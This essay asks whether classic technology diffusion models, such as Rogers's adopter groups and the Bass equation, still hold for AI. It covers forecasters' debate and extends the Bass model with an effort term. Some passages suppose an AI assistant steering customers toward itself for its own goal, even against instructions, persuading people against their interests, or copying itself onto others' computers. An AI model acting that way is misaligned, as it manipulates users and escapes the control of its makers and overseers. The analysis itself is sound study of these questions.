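# Do technology diffusion models still hold for AI systems that can drive their own adoption?

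## What technology diffusion models describe and assume

The diffusion of a technology is its spread through a population of users over time. Rural sociologists were studying it by the 1940s, when they asked Iowa farmers what year they had first planted hybrid corn. Economists and marketing researchers followed, and together these fields built a small family of models that forecasters still use for new technologies, including AI. The models describe how many people or firms will eventually use a technology and how long they will take to adopt it.

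Forecasts of AI often don't distinguish between availability, use and productive use. Deployment means making a capability available to users, as when a company opens a chatbot service. Diffusion, strictly, means regular use, which can come much later. Integration means changing workflows, organisations and rules so that the technology does productive work. A hospital's doctors might use a diagnostic program every day while the hospital keeps its old appointment system and sign-off procedure. The program has then diffused among the doctors, but the hospital has integrated it very little.

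Diffusion models also begin with a working product that somebody has already started to use. They leave out the delay between an invention and its first practical introduction, and they leave out most inventions, which people ignore altogether. *Time for a Change*, a history of how innovations spread, cites an analysis of several hundred major innovations in which this delay was typically fifteen to forty years.

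### The S-curve and Rogers's adopter groups

The share of users plotted against time usually forms an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, steepens, and flattens as it nears a ceiling. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, found this shape almost everywhere that American farmers took up hybrid seed, and noted the same pattern for combines, corn pickers and balers, and for new drugs among doctors. He pointed out that this regularity lets economists summarize a large body of data with three numbers: the date adoption begins (the origin), its relative speed (the slope) and its final level (the ceiling).

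The sociologist Everett Rogers gave the best-known description of the people along the curve in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). When the cumulative number of adopters forms an S-curve, the number of new adopters in each period forms a bell curve. Rogers treated the bell curve as a normal distribution and divided adopters into five groups by cutting it at whole standard deviations from the average adoption date. The descriptions in the last column follow *Adopter categories* (1998), a set of teaching notes.

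| Group | Share of all adopters | When they adopt | Character |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Innovators | 2.5% | More than two standard deviations before the average date | Venturesome |
| Early adopters | 13.5% | Between two and one before | Respected by peers, want to reduce uncertainty |
| Early majority | 34% | Within one before | Deliberate, follow rather than lead |
| Late majority | 34% | Within one after | Sceptical, respond to economic or peer pressure |
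| Laggards | 16% | More than one after | Wait until failure is ruled out, or until someone forces the change |

Rogers took the percentages from the normal distribution rather than from counts of adopters. They are shares of everyone who will *ever* adopt, and nobody knows that total while adoption is under way. An analyst who says a technology has "reached the early majority" is therefore assuming a total, usually without saying so.

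### The Bass model

Rogers described the groups but gave no equation for the speed at which a population passes through them. Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, supplied one in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), where he tested it on eleven household products and used it to forecast sales of colour televisions. In its usual form the equation is

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t, and dF/dt is how fast that share is growing. The ceiling M is the number of eventual adopters, so M times F is the number who have adopted so far. The share who have yet to adopt is 1 − F, and p + qF is the rate at which those people adopt. The coefficient of innovation, p, is a constant tendency to adopt regardless of what others have done, for instance because of advertising. The coefficient of imitation, q, multiplies F, so its effect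 grows as more people adopt and talk about the product.

Across published applications p averages about 0.03 a year and q about 0.38. With those values adoption starts at 3 percentage points a year, since F is zero and only p is at work. At the halfway mark the speed is (0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5) × 0.5, or 11 points a year. When 90% have adopted it is back below 4 points, because so few holdouts remain. To find out how long all this takes one has to solve the equation, which gives

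F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) e^(−(p+q)t))

Setting F to one half and solving for t gives t = ln(2 + q/p) / (p + q). With the average values, this is ln(14.67) / 0.41, or about 6.5 years. One tenth of adopters have adopted after a little over two years, and nine tenths after just under twelve.

The calculation doesn't depend on M, the number of eventual adopters. Half of them adopt within 6.5 years whether M is ten thousand or a billion, so a forecaster can get the timing right and the size of the market badly wrong.

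Different values of p and q give very different curves. When p is larger than q, sales are highest on release and fall afterwards. *The Bass Model* (Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn) gives blockbuster films as an example. Forecasters therefore need to choose the values before a new product has much sales data, and one way is to borrow them from similar products. *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) pooled 213 applications from 15 articles, related the parameters to the type of innovation, the country and the estimation method, and showed how to combine the pooled results with early data on a new product.

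Lilien and colleagues warn that values borrowed from past products make the forecast for any new product too optimistic, because the historical record consists mostly of products that succeeded. Estimating p and q from a product's own sales avoids that problem but takes several periods of data, and by then the firm has made its big investment decisions. The basic model also assumes that M and q are fixed, that adoption is a yes-or-no event, that everyone can meet everyone else, and that all word of mouth is favourable. Researchers have since relaxed each of these assumptions, for example in a generalised version that adds price and advertising.

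### Imitation or individual thresholds

Economists class the Bass model as an epidemic model because adoption spreads from users to non-users much as an infection does. Paul Geroski's survey, *Models of Technology Diffusion*, contrasts epidemic models with a rival account, the probit or threshold model. In an epidemic model, people are slow to adopt because they lack information about what the technology does and how to use it. In a probit model, firms may know all about the technology, but they differ in their goals and abilities, and each one adopts when the gain exceeds its own cost.

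Differences among firms are enough to produce an S-curve, even if no firm copies another. Suppose that switching to a machine would cost most firms about $100,000, a few far less and a few far more, and that the gain from owning it rises steadily as the machine improves. Hardly any firms switch while the gain climbs from $20,000 to $50,000. Most switch within a short time as it passes $100,000, and the firms with the highest costs follow gradually. If G(c) is the share of firms whose cost is no higher than c, and b(t) is the gain at time t, the share that has adopted is G(b(t)). In *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe*, Cabral credits the idea to a 1969 paper by the economic historian Paul David that remained unpublished for many years.

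The two accounts can predict different things even where they fit the same data. If imitation drives adoption, each new user makes the next one more likely, so adoption sustains itself. Under a pure threshold model, adoption stops as soon as the gain stops rising or the cost stops falling. However, Stokey (2021) observes that the cost of adoption falls as a technology improves, so early adoption by some users makes adoption easier for a broader set later. This looks very much like contagion to an outside observer, which makes the two accounts harder to tell apart.

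Hybrid corn is the classic case for the economic side. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted a logistic curve (the Bass curve with p set to zero) to data for individual states and crop-reporting districts, then asked why the origins, slopes and ceilings differed so much from place to place. Parts of Iowa had a tenth of their corn acreage in hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach that share until after 1948. The late supply of suitable seed helps explain the delay, which need not mean that southern farmers were slow to accept hybrids. A hybrid bred for Iowa does poorly in Alabama, so breeders had to develop strains for each locality separately. Seed companies went first to the districts where they expected to sell the most seed, and good southern hybrids began to appear only in the mid-1940s.

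Once hybrid seed was on sale, how fast farmers adopted it depended largely on profit. Hybrids outyielded ordinary corn by roughly 15 to 20% almost everywhere, so switching added far more bushels per acre on rich land than on poor land. Hybrids went from 12% to 88% of corn acreage in four years in the fastest districts, and in eight years where the adoption curve was half as steep. The final share of acreage also depended on profit. It came close to 100% in most of the Corn Belt, but settled at about 30 to 60% on the dry western fringe, where many farmers stood to lose money by switching.

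The Iowa evidence is also partly consistent with the epidemic view. Almost no farmer planted a whole crop of hybrids in the first year of trying them. Griliches thought farmers were testing the seed for themselves, and argued that they would notice a large difference in yield sooner than a small one. He accepted that personality and education might decide which farmer went first, but thought such differences largely cancelled out across a region. He also admitted that the data could not cleanly separate the effects of poor corn land from those of poor people, since the two often went together.

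The economist Edwin Mansfield extended the study of diffusion to industrial firms in 1961. Metcalfe's *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation* describes his model, in which the proportion of remaining holdouts who adopt in a given period depends on how many firms have already adopted and on the innovation's profitability and capital cost. This makes the model a hybrid, although it is sometimes classed as a threshold model because profit matters so much in it. Across 12 innovations in four industries, it took 5 to 10 years on average for half the firms to begin using an important innovation, and in many cases it took longer. Profitability and capital cost accounted for about nine tenths of the variation in speed, though 12 innovations is a small sample for such a strong result.

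Those figures count firms that had begun to use a technology, and firms can take years to finish adopting it. In a later study of 30 American railroads switching from steam to diesel, Mansfield found that more than 70% needed over eight years to convert fully, and a tenth needed over fourteen. A technology's share of an industry's output depends on its spread both between firms and within them. A survey that asks companies whether they use AI at all measures only the spread between firms.

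Metcalfe warns that the ceiling and the speed of adoption may change over time, which matters when fitting a curve to early data. If the ceiling grows along an S-curve, adoption can follow one S-curve stacked on another. Many real curves also bend before the halfway point. A good fit to past adoption does not establish which process produced that adoption or whether the process will continue.

### Lags between countries

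Technologies also reach some countries later than others. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over roughly two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lags varied widely, and countries adopted newer technologies sooner after invention than older ones. Comin and Hobijn attributed at least a quarter of the differences in income per head between countries to differences in adoption.

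The 45-year lag and the 6.5 years from the Bass example cover different intervals, so they can't be compared directly. Comin and Hobijn measure from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, whereas the Bass calculation runs from launch in a single market until half of the eventual adopters have joined. The shortening of the lags is arguably the more useful finding for AI, because it means that an average over two centuries is probably too slow a benchmark for a technology that people reach over the internet.

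### Why factories took forty years to electrify

Economists who argue that a technology can work long before it yields economic gains most often cite factory electrification, which Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Commercial power stations opened in London and New York in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took about two more decades to reach half. *To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies* (Rinehart, 2024) quotes David's view that the change was "a long-delayed and far from automatic business", with no real momentum until after 1914–17.

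Factories were slow to electrify mainly because their buildings were designed for steam, not because owners hadn't heard of electricity. A steam-powered factory had one large engine turning long overhead shafts, with belts running down to each machine. Machines stood where the shafts could reach them, often on several floors, and the building had to be heavy enough to support it all. The first owners to electrify mostly replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but brought few other benefits.

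The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Factories then no longer needed the shafts that had dictated their layout. Owners could put up lighter single-storey buildings, place machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But that required a new factory, and few owners would scrap a sound building to get better motors. Electricity also had to become cheap. In David's account, the turning point came when regulated utilities cut their rates relative to other prices and central stations replaced factories' own generators.

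Productivity growth in American manufacturing jumped by about five percentage points in the 1920s compared with the decade before, and David found that the growth of electric motor capacity accounted statistically for roughly half of the jump. Electric motors had worked since the 1880s, but they didn't change output much until there were new buildings, cheap power and a generation of engineers who knew how to lay out a plant. An S-curve would fit the spread of motors reasonably well, but word of mouth, which q represents in the models, had little to do with the timing.

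Money already invested in buildings is only one source of such delay. Rinehart also describes how AT&T kept human telephone operators for decades after the invention of the automatic switchboard because so much of its business was organized around them. The last manual switchboard in the United States closed in 1991, about a century after the first automatic one appeared.

### The productivity J-curve

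Reorganisation on this scale also distorts the statistics used to judge whether a technology works. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this effect in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose a firm with 100 workers makes 100 units a day. It moves ten of them off production to redesign procedures, clean up records and train colleagues on a new system. The firm now makes 90 units with the same 100 workers, so measured productivity falls by 10%, although nobody has become worse at their job. The ten workers are building something valuable, but national accounts mostly don't count it as output because it is intangible and has no price.

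Later the error reverses. The redesigned firm makes 120 units with its 100 workers, and the statistics record the whole gain in that year but omit the earlier investment that produced it. Measured productivity first dips below its true path and then climbs above it, tracing a rough J. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues corrected American figures for this kind of hidden investment related to computer hardware and software, the level of productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than in the official measures.

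So flat productivity data from the early years of AI are equally weak evidence that AI does not work and that a boom is coming. A firm that spends staff time on a useless system shows the same early dip as a firm that spends it on a useful one, and the difference shows only in whether productivity later rises.

### Three assumptions the models share

Despite their differences, these models share three assumptions, which their users rarely state because they were obviously true for seed corn and diesel engines.

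**Adopters are people or organisations that choose.** The adopter is a consumer in the Bass model, a farmer in Griliches's work and a firm in Mansfield's. Most of the delay in the models comes from these adopters' habits, doubts and budgets. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. If an agent chooses which other software to use, part of the adopting population is no longer human, and there is no particular reason to expect the agent to take 6.5 years to decide.

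**The technology does not act on the adopters.** In these models, people talk about a product and its seller advertises it, but the product does neither. This was never perfectly true. Hotmail, a free email service launched in 1996, added a line promoting itself to the messages its customers sent, so every use was also an advertisement. But a person at Hotmail wrote that line, and it was the same for everyone. A system that can hold a conversation, answer an objection and then do the installation could affect p, q and the cost of switching at once.

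**People do the work of improving the technology.** Economists have long known that products get better as they spread. Metcalfe stresses that suppliers and users learn from experience, so that diffusion and innovation drive each other. In his account, the number of skilled people limits how fast this happens. Griliches called hybrid corn the invention of "a new method of innovating", since it gave breeders a procedure for producing superior strains anywhere. Farmers in Alabama still had to wait for breeders to use it. AI systems that write code and run experiments may do some of the work of improving AI themselves.

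Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, also find the older models inadequate for AI, but for different reasons. They object that models in the tradition of Rogers and Bass treat adoption paths as relatively independent and so miss the feedback among users, firms and related technologies. In their own model, each technology grows along a logistic curve whose ceiling rises as neighbouring technologies develop. This relaxes the fixed ceiling but leaves the three assumptions largely unchanged, because the model has no term for a technology that persuades a buyer or does its own research.

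Adoption can still follow an S-curve when one of the model's assumptions fails. If AI systems raised p or q by a fixed amount, the same equation would hold with new values. Forecasting would be harder if p and q kept changing as the technology spread and improved, because values estimated from the first few years would give misleading forecasts for the next few.

### Three forms of self-driven adoption

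Self-driven adoption occurs when a technology's own actions help it spread. The term covers three different situations, which one example can illustrate. An AI assistant advises an office to move its records into a format that the assistant handles well and competing products handle badly. The office agrees, and a year later it uses the assistant for nearly everything.

The advice may simply have been good because the format suited the work, and heavier use was an unplanned *side effect*. Alternatively, the company that sells the assistant may have trained or instructed it to steer customers that way, which makes the assistant its *maker's instrument*. Or the assistant may have pushed the format because being used more widely served a *goal of its own* that neither the office nor the maker had given it.

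The adoption figures for that office would be identical in all three cases, so usage data alone cannot distinguish them. Evidence that the assistant's work raised later use is enough to establish a side effect. Showing that the assistant was its maker's instrument takes evidence about the maker, such as its instructions to the system or the behaviour it rewarded in training. A claim about the system's own goal needs much more, for instance evidence that it keeps promoting itself when instructed not to, or when doing so makes its work for the customer worse. The difference often doesn't matter for forecasting how fast AI will spread, but it matters to a regulator who wants to slow the spread, because ordering the maker to change its instructions would stop the assistant from promoting itself on the maker's behalf but would not affect adoption that results from good advice.

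## Why forecasters disagree about applying them to AI

Forecasters mostly agree about how hybrid corn and electric motors spread, but they disagree about whether that history is any guide to a technology that might improve its own software, answer a buyer's objections and set itself up. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call this the "diffusion crux". They use "crux" to mean a specific empirical question whose answer changes the forecast, in this case how quickly artificial general intelligence (AGI) would transform the economy and society if it arrived. They define AGI mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

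### The diffusion crux

Sarma and colleagues treat this question separately from how soon AGI will arrive and how fast capabilities will grow afterwards. AI could improve rapidly inside a few laboratories while most firms changed little, and outsiders would then know little about the laboratories' systems. It could also improve gradually but spread quickly. The forecasters they call economic sceptics may expect AGI soon but economic transformation only in the 2040s or later.

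The evidence forecasters gathered is mixed. ChatGPT gained users very quickly, but sign-ups are a poor measure of integration. Researchers tracking the Danish labour market found minimal effects through early 2024, which is consistent with slow integration but also with the early dip of a productivity J-curve. Users' impressions may not help much. In a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, experienced programmers were 19% slower with the AI tools of early 2025 but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, so the 19% is no guide to current ones, but the programmers' mistake is a good reason to be wary of surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

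Sarma and colleagues therefore doubt that gradually accumulating data will settle the question. People who expect rapid diffusion can explain away any disappointing figure by saying that today's systems are too weak to solve their own deployment problems, while those who expect slow diffusion can dismiss any impressive new model by saying that capability was never the constraint. In their view, an answer may have to wait until far more capable systems meet real barriers, or until there is a theory of how much capability is enough.

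That is probably too pessimistic. If more capable systems overcome barriers more easily, the delay between a model's release and its productive use should shrink with each generation, and researchers can check this before AGI exists. The check would mislead only if the effect appeared suddenly at some threshold. That could happen, but anyone who predicts it should say roughly where the threshold is.

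### Speed limits outside the AI system

The best-known case for slow diffusion comes from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they predicted that AI's transformative effects would take decades. They also classed electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the term doesn't mean minor. They rejected "the notion of AI itself as an agent in determining its future". This rules out an AI system driving its own adoption to pursue its own goal, but not a system doing so as a side effect of giving good advice.

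Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to economy into four stages. *Invention* produces new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. *Innovation* turns methods into products. Narayanan gives the example of an AI code editor in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. During *early adoption*, individuals learn to use the products, perhaps to build simple apps. During *adaptation*, organisations, professions and laws change, so this stage largely corresponds to integration.

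Each stage has its own speed limit. Adaptation may be the least predictable, because many parties have to agree before anything changes. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising.

A hypothetical example illustrates why they think self-improving AI couldn't remove such limits. Suppose researchers need one year to invent a diagnostic method and two to turn it into a tested product. Doctors then take two years to learn it, and hospitals and insurers take three to settle who is liable for its errors. If AI cut the invention stage to nothing, the total would fall only from eight years to seven. If AI also halved every later stage, the total would be three and a half years. In practice, the stages overlap. Both camps can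 accept that AI will speed up invention, but they disagree about how much an AI system's own work can shorten the later stages.

Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes from decisions where errors can do serious harm. Their opponents at the AI Futures Project quote it at length in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour or outcomes, including criminal risk and child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They gave safety as a major reason. A sepsis prediction tool made by the health software company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. This is decent evidence about software that an institution has to buy, approve and install, but much weaker evidence about a chatbot that a doctor can open on a phone.

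Narayanan and Kapoor have restated their thesis several times. The version in the September 2025 guide centres on the claim that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the AI systems, so nobody can overcome them "simply by having AI go off and improve its own technical design". The "should be" makes the thesis harder to test. If a government abolished drug trials because AI had made them look unnecessary, the forecast would fail, but they could still say the government had made a mistake. They accept that their view is "as much a prescription as a prediction".

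They also wrote that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of the thesis, because it predicts gradual effects even when capabilities advance quickly. Faster integration would count against the thesis. They took some encouragement from OpenAI sending engineers to work with the machinery maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on fitting AI to farm work. People were doing the work of adoption in at least that case.

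By July 2026, Narayanan was conceding more about where the framework might stop applying. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) called it correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement (RSI), a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human work. Ten months earlier, he and Kapoor had said that the thesis held even if AI improved its own capabilities. He still said that no milestone in a company's laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

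In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a nonprofit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, partly by regularly testing whether AI agents can do open-ended research. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit transformation more than AI capabilities will, but they now want to reduce these bottlenecks as well as forecast them. For example, they respond to the objection that clinical trials will slow down AI-designed drugs by asking how to make the trials faster.

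That programme is sensible, but it makes the evidence harder to interpret. If drug approvals speed up over the next few years, officials may have reformed the process, or AI may have done work that used to take people months. Only the second explanation would support the idea that capable systems remove their own obstacles, so a useful record of adoption has to include who or what shortened each delay.

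### Systems that remove their own obstacles

Sarma and colleagues trace the case for rapid diffusion to *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. They say he expects highly capable systems to adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems, while commercial and geopolitical competition pushes everyone to adopt them. A newly hired accountant reads the files, asks colleagues questions and works around whatever is badly organised, so the firm doesn't have to redesign its offices. An AI system that could do the same would require far less reorganisation than electric motors did, though it might still need a licence and an insurer willing to cover its mistakes.

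They also cite a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, in which automating even part of cognitive work creates feedback that speeds up what follows. In their chapter on diffusion, they say this feedback accelerates adoption, but elsewhere in the same review they describe it as AI accelerating AI *research*. (Language models drafted most of the review, and the human authors checked and revised it.) Faster research shortens only the first of Narayanan and Kapoor's four stages, so the model implies faster adoption only with the added assumption that better systems also shorten the later stages.

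The most direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor came in the summer of 2025 from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. Its members are best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published that April in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass human abilities. The group argued that Narayanan and Kapoor had studied the most cautious adopters, whereas the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may have been slow to install prediction software, but one study found that 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Another found that AI use among legal professionals had risen from 19% to 79% in a year. These professionals didn't need a committee to approve a new system, because people can consult a language model much as a lawyer consults a paralegal.

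These figures are good evidence that general-purpose AI can enter a workplace without going through the purchasing department, but not that institutions have integrated it into how they work. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot works in the same hospital, under the same rules, as one who doesn't. Neither camp has yet shown whether such informal use eventually forces institutions to change or just continues alongside the old procedures.

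The AI Futures Project also argues that most of the economy doesn't need to adopt AI early. In its scenario, the important adopters are the AI laboratories, the government (especially politicians and their staff) and the military. Laboratories face little regulation, know how to use AI and already use their own latest models. A survey found that 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The US Defense Department had signed $800 million in contracts with four AI companies, which the Project had not expected until late 2026, but the contracts don't show how much soldiers or officials use the products.

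If they are right, the average adopter hardly matters, because a few organisations among Rogers's innovators could use AI to change the world before everyone else adopts it. A Bass model could then correctly predict how AI spreads among dentists, for example, without predicting that more important change.

The argument is weaker on how those few organisations would change everything else. The AI Futures Project suggest that laboratories with superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could use it to overcome other bottlenecks, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. They offer little evidence for this, and it's hard to see what evidence they could offer yet. They accept that factories present more barriers, particularly where firms need robots or new buildings, but don't consider these insurmountable.

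Forecasters who expect faster adoption dispute the claim that real-world testing sets a fixed limit on its pace. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, while self-driving cars have taken decades, so the limit depends on how much experience a learner needs. Future AI systems may need less, which could shorten product development considerably. Approval would speed up less, because a regulator who wants to know how often a system fails still needs many observations, however quickly the system learned.

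### What the two camps agree on

Kapoor and Narayanan discussed their differences with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and with Nicholas Carlini, who brought the group together. Their joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, narrows the dispute. All of them broadly accept that AI will be a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning systems that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. Until then they expect fairly gradual diffusion, as industries hand over tasks one at a time and build the workflows to support them. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen add that AI might stop being normal somewhat before that point.

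Kapoor and Narayanan concede in turn that if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, the world won't be normal and their framework will have failed or stopped being useful. They don't expect this, because they think building such a system requires feedback from the real world, which would slow it down. The three *AI 2027* forecasters gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, two to four years later than their medians when they published the scenario.

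Both camps would therefore accept something like an ordinary diffusion curve for the next few years, provided that strong AGI doesn't arrive in that time. But a forecast that runs to 2040 depends on a view about strong AGI, whether or not the forecaster mentions one.

Rivals can agree and still be wrong. The group also expected that AI systems would be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, and that forecast already looks doubtful. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (September 2026), the economists Moll and Imas cited OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a sign that an explosion in capabilities was already happening. They still expected long and variable lags before it affected growth.

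Both camps also think people can change the pace. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, which expects AI to overcome most barriers, had proposed that governments and companies delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research.

### What people expect by 2030

Forecasts of AI's economic effects combine a guess about capabilities with a guess about diffusion. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used a survey designed to separate the two. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the economy under each scenario. The scenarios described capabilities, not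 adoption, and a capability counted only if AI could match people on cost and reliability.

Economists gave a 47% chance to moderate progress, in which AI can do almost any five-day freelance software job. They gave 14% to rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Yet the median respondent in every group forecast annual economic growth of about 2.5%, modestly above the 1.7 to 2.0% in typical official and private projections. Even assuming rapid progress, economists expected growth of 3.5%, with an 80% range for 2050 of 1% to 7%.

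Karger and colleagues calculated that most of the disagreement among experts came from their views on the economic effects of highly capable AI, and less from their views on how fast AI would improve. Experts who agreed on the same scenario for AI's capabilities would still disagree widely about the economy.

This supports the view that diffusion is a crux, but it doesn't favour either side. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that some economists, in their written reasons, pointed to the decades that passed before electrification, cars and personal computers raised productivity. Their forecasts assume that this historical pattern applies to AI, which is the point in dispute, so they aren't independent evidence that it does.

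A different comparison gave almost the opposite result. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed American adults and the staff of their own company, the AI developer Anthropic. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of adults. But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups differed mainly about capabilities, though Anthropic's staff have a stake in AI's success. The results are compatible because the earlier one concerns disagreement among experts about growth, while this one concerns a gap between insiders and the public.

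Later surveys suggest that expectations for AI are rising, but that most forecasters don't expect a sharp change soon. *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026) reports that in a Forecasting Research Institute survey in spring 2026, about 80% of each group thought the world at the end of 2030 would look much like that of 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, around the same time, 53% of a panel of experts thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century" by 2040, comparable to electricity, up from 38% nine months earlier.

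The same panel may have been too cautious about capabilities. When the survey opened in April, the best model could complete software tasks that take a skilled human 1.5 hours, with 80% success. The panel's median forecast was 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR measured 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model before the survey closed, so most of the predicted increase had happened with more than seven months left. There is no comparable test yet of the panel's beliefs about diffusion.

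### Claims on which the camps predict different observations

Neither camp has published many direct predictions, so most of those in this table are inferred from their arguments. The growth figures come from economists. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes an "extreme" scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and growth reaches 15% a year by 2030. Moll and Imas consider 4–5% a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. Growth is the slowest of these indicators to respond, and an early dip would be hard to interpret because of the J-curve.

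| Claim | If the main limits are outside AI systems | If capable AI can remove them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better models shorten the delay before productive use | The delay in a given industry stays much the same across model generations | The delay shrinks with each generation, even where the rules stay the same |
| AI can do the work of installing itself | Customers need about as much help from engineers and trainers as before | Human hours per installation fall sharply while integration deepens |
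| Informal use changes institutions | Hospitals and courts keep their old procedures long after staff start using AI | Formal procedures soon change to match what staff already do |
| The most aggressive adopters set the pace | Laboratories and ministries use AI heavily for years while most firms change slowly | Cautious organisations soon follow or lose ground |
| Automating AI research speeds up adoption elsewhere | Capabilities jump, but integration outside the laboratories continues at its old pace | Integration speeds up soon after capabilities do |
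| AI can persuade people to act against their own interests better than trained humans can | Trained humans keep up | AI clearly outperforms them |
| Growth reaches double digits by the late 2030s | Growth stays near or below the 4–5% of Moll and Imas | Growth passes 10%, as in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues |

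## Adding the technology's own influence to the equations

In its basic form, the Bass model has no term for price or advertising, although sellers use both to speed up sales. Bass, Krishnan and Jain (1994), in *Why the Bass Model Fits without Decision Variables*, added one. Their generalised Bass model multiplies the whole adoption rate by an effort term, x(t):

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F) × x(t)

As before, F is the share who have adopted, p sets the rate of independent adoption and q sets the strength of imitation. When x is 1, the equation is the basic Bass model. When x is 2, non-users adopt at twice the usual rate, whether independently or by copying others.

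Persuasion therefore already has a place in the standard theory. An AI system that talked people into using it would raise x(t) in the same way a sales campaign does. Early studies applied the equation to room air conditioners, colour televisions and clothes dryers, so all the marketing effort came from the companies that sold them.

### How the effort term works

Lilien and colleagues build x(t) from changes in price and advertising:

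x(t) = 1 + α × (proportional fall in price) + β × (proportional rise in advertising)

If α is 2, a 10% price cut adds 0.2 to x, so adoption runs 20% faster. A cut in advertising counts as no change. Because the formula uses changes, a firm that doubles its advertising and keeps it there raises x for only one period, after which x returns to 1. Lilien and colleagues also describe a simpler version that measures the level of effort against a base of 1. In that version, x stays at 2 for as long as advertising stays doubled.

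An AI assistant that is equally persuasive every day would raise x only briefly in the first version, but permanently in the second. The calculations below use the second version because it probably suits a system that talks to each potential customer afresh.

The effort term also explains why the basic model, which lacks this term, fits past sales so well. If a product's price falls by the same percentage each year, x is a constant, and multiplying p and q by a constant gives another Bass curve. The fitted values of p and q then include the effect of the seller's effort, so the usual averages, 0.03 and 0.38 a year, already reflect a normal amount of price-cutting and advertising. An AI system that replaced a sales team would not justify higher values unless it sold harder, or better, than the sellers of earlier products did.

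An AI system could alter the model in four ways, and some require much more than a larger x.

| Change | Hypothetical example | What the forecaster needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faster adoption under the same ceiling | An assistant answers buyers' objections well | New values for p, q or x |
| A rising ceiling | A new version can do work the old one couldn't | A second equation, for M |
| Effort that depends on adoption | Revenue from users pays for a more persuasive system | A second equation, for x |
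| Spread without an adopter's decision | A system copies itself onto other people's computers | A different model |

### Faster adoption under the same ceiling

The figures in the next table are illustrative calculations, not estimates for AI. They start from the average values of p and q and give the number of years until 10%, 50% and 90% of eventual adopters have adopted.

| Assumption | 10% | 50% | 90% |
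| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average values (p = 0.03, q = 0.38) | 2.3 | 6.5 | 11.8 |
| q doubles | 1.7 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| p doubles | 1.4 | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| Both double | 1.1 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| Effort starts at 1 and doubles every year | 1.4 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

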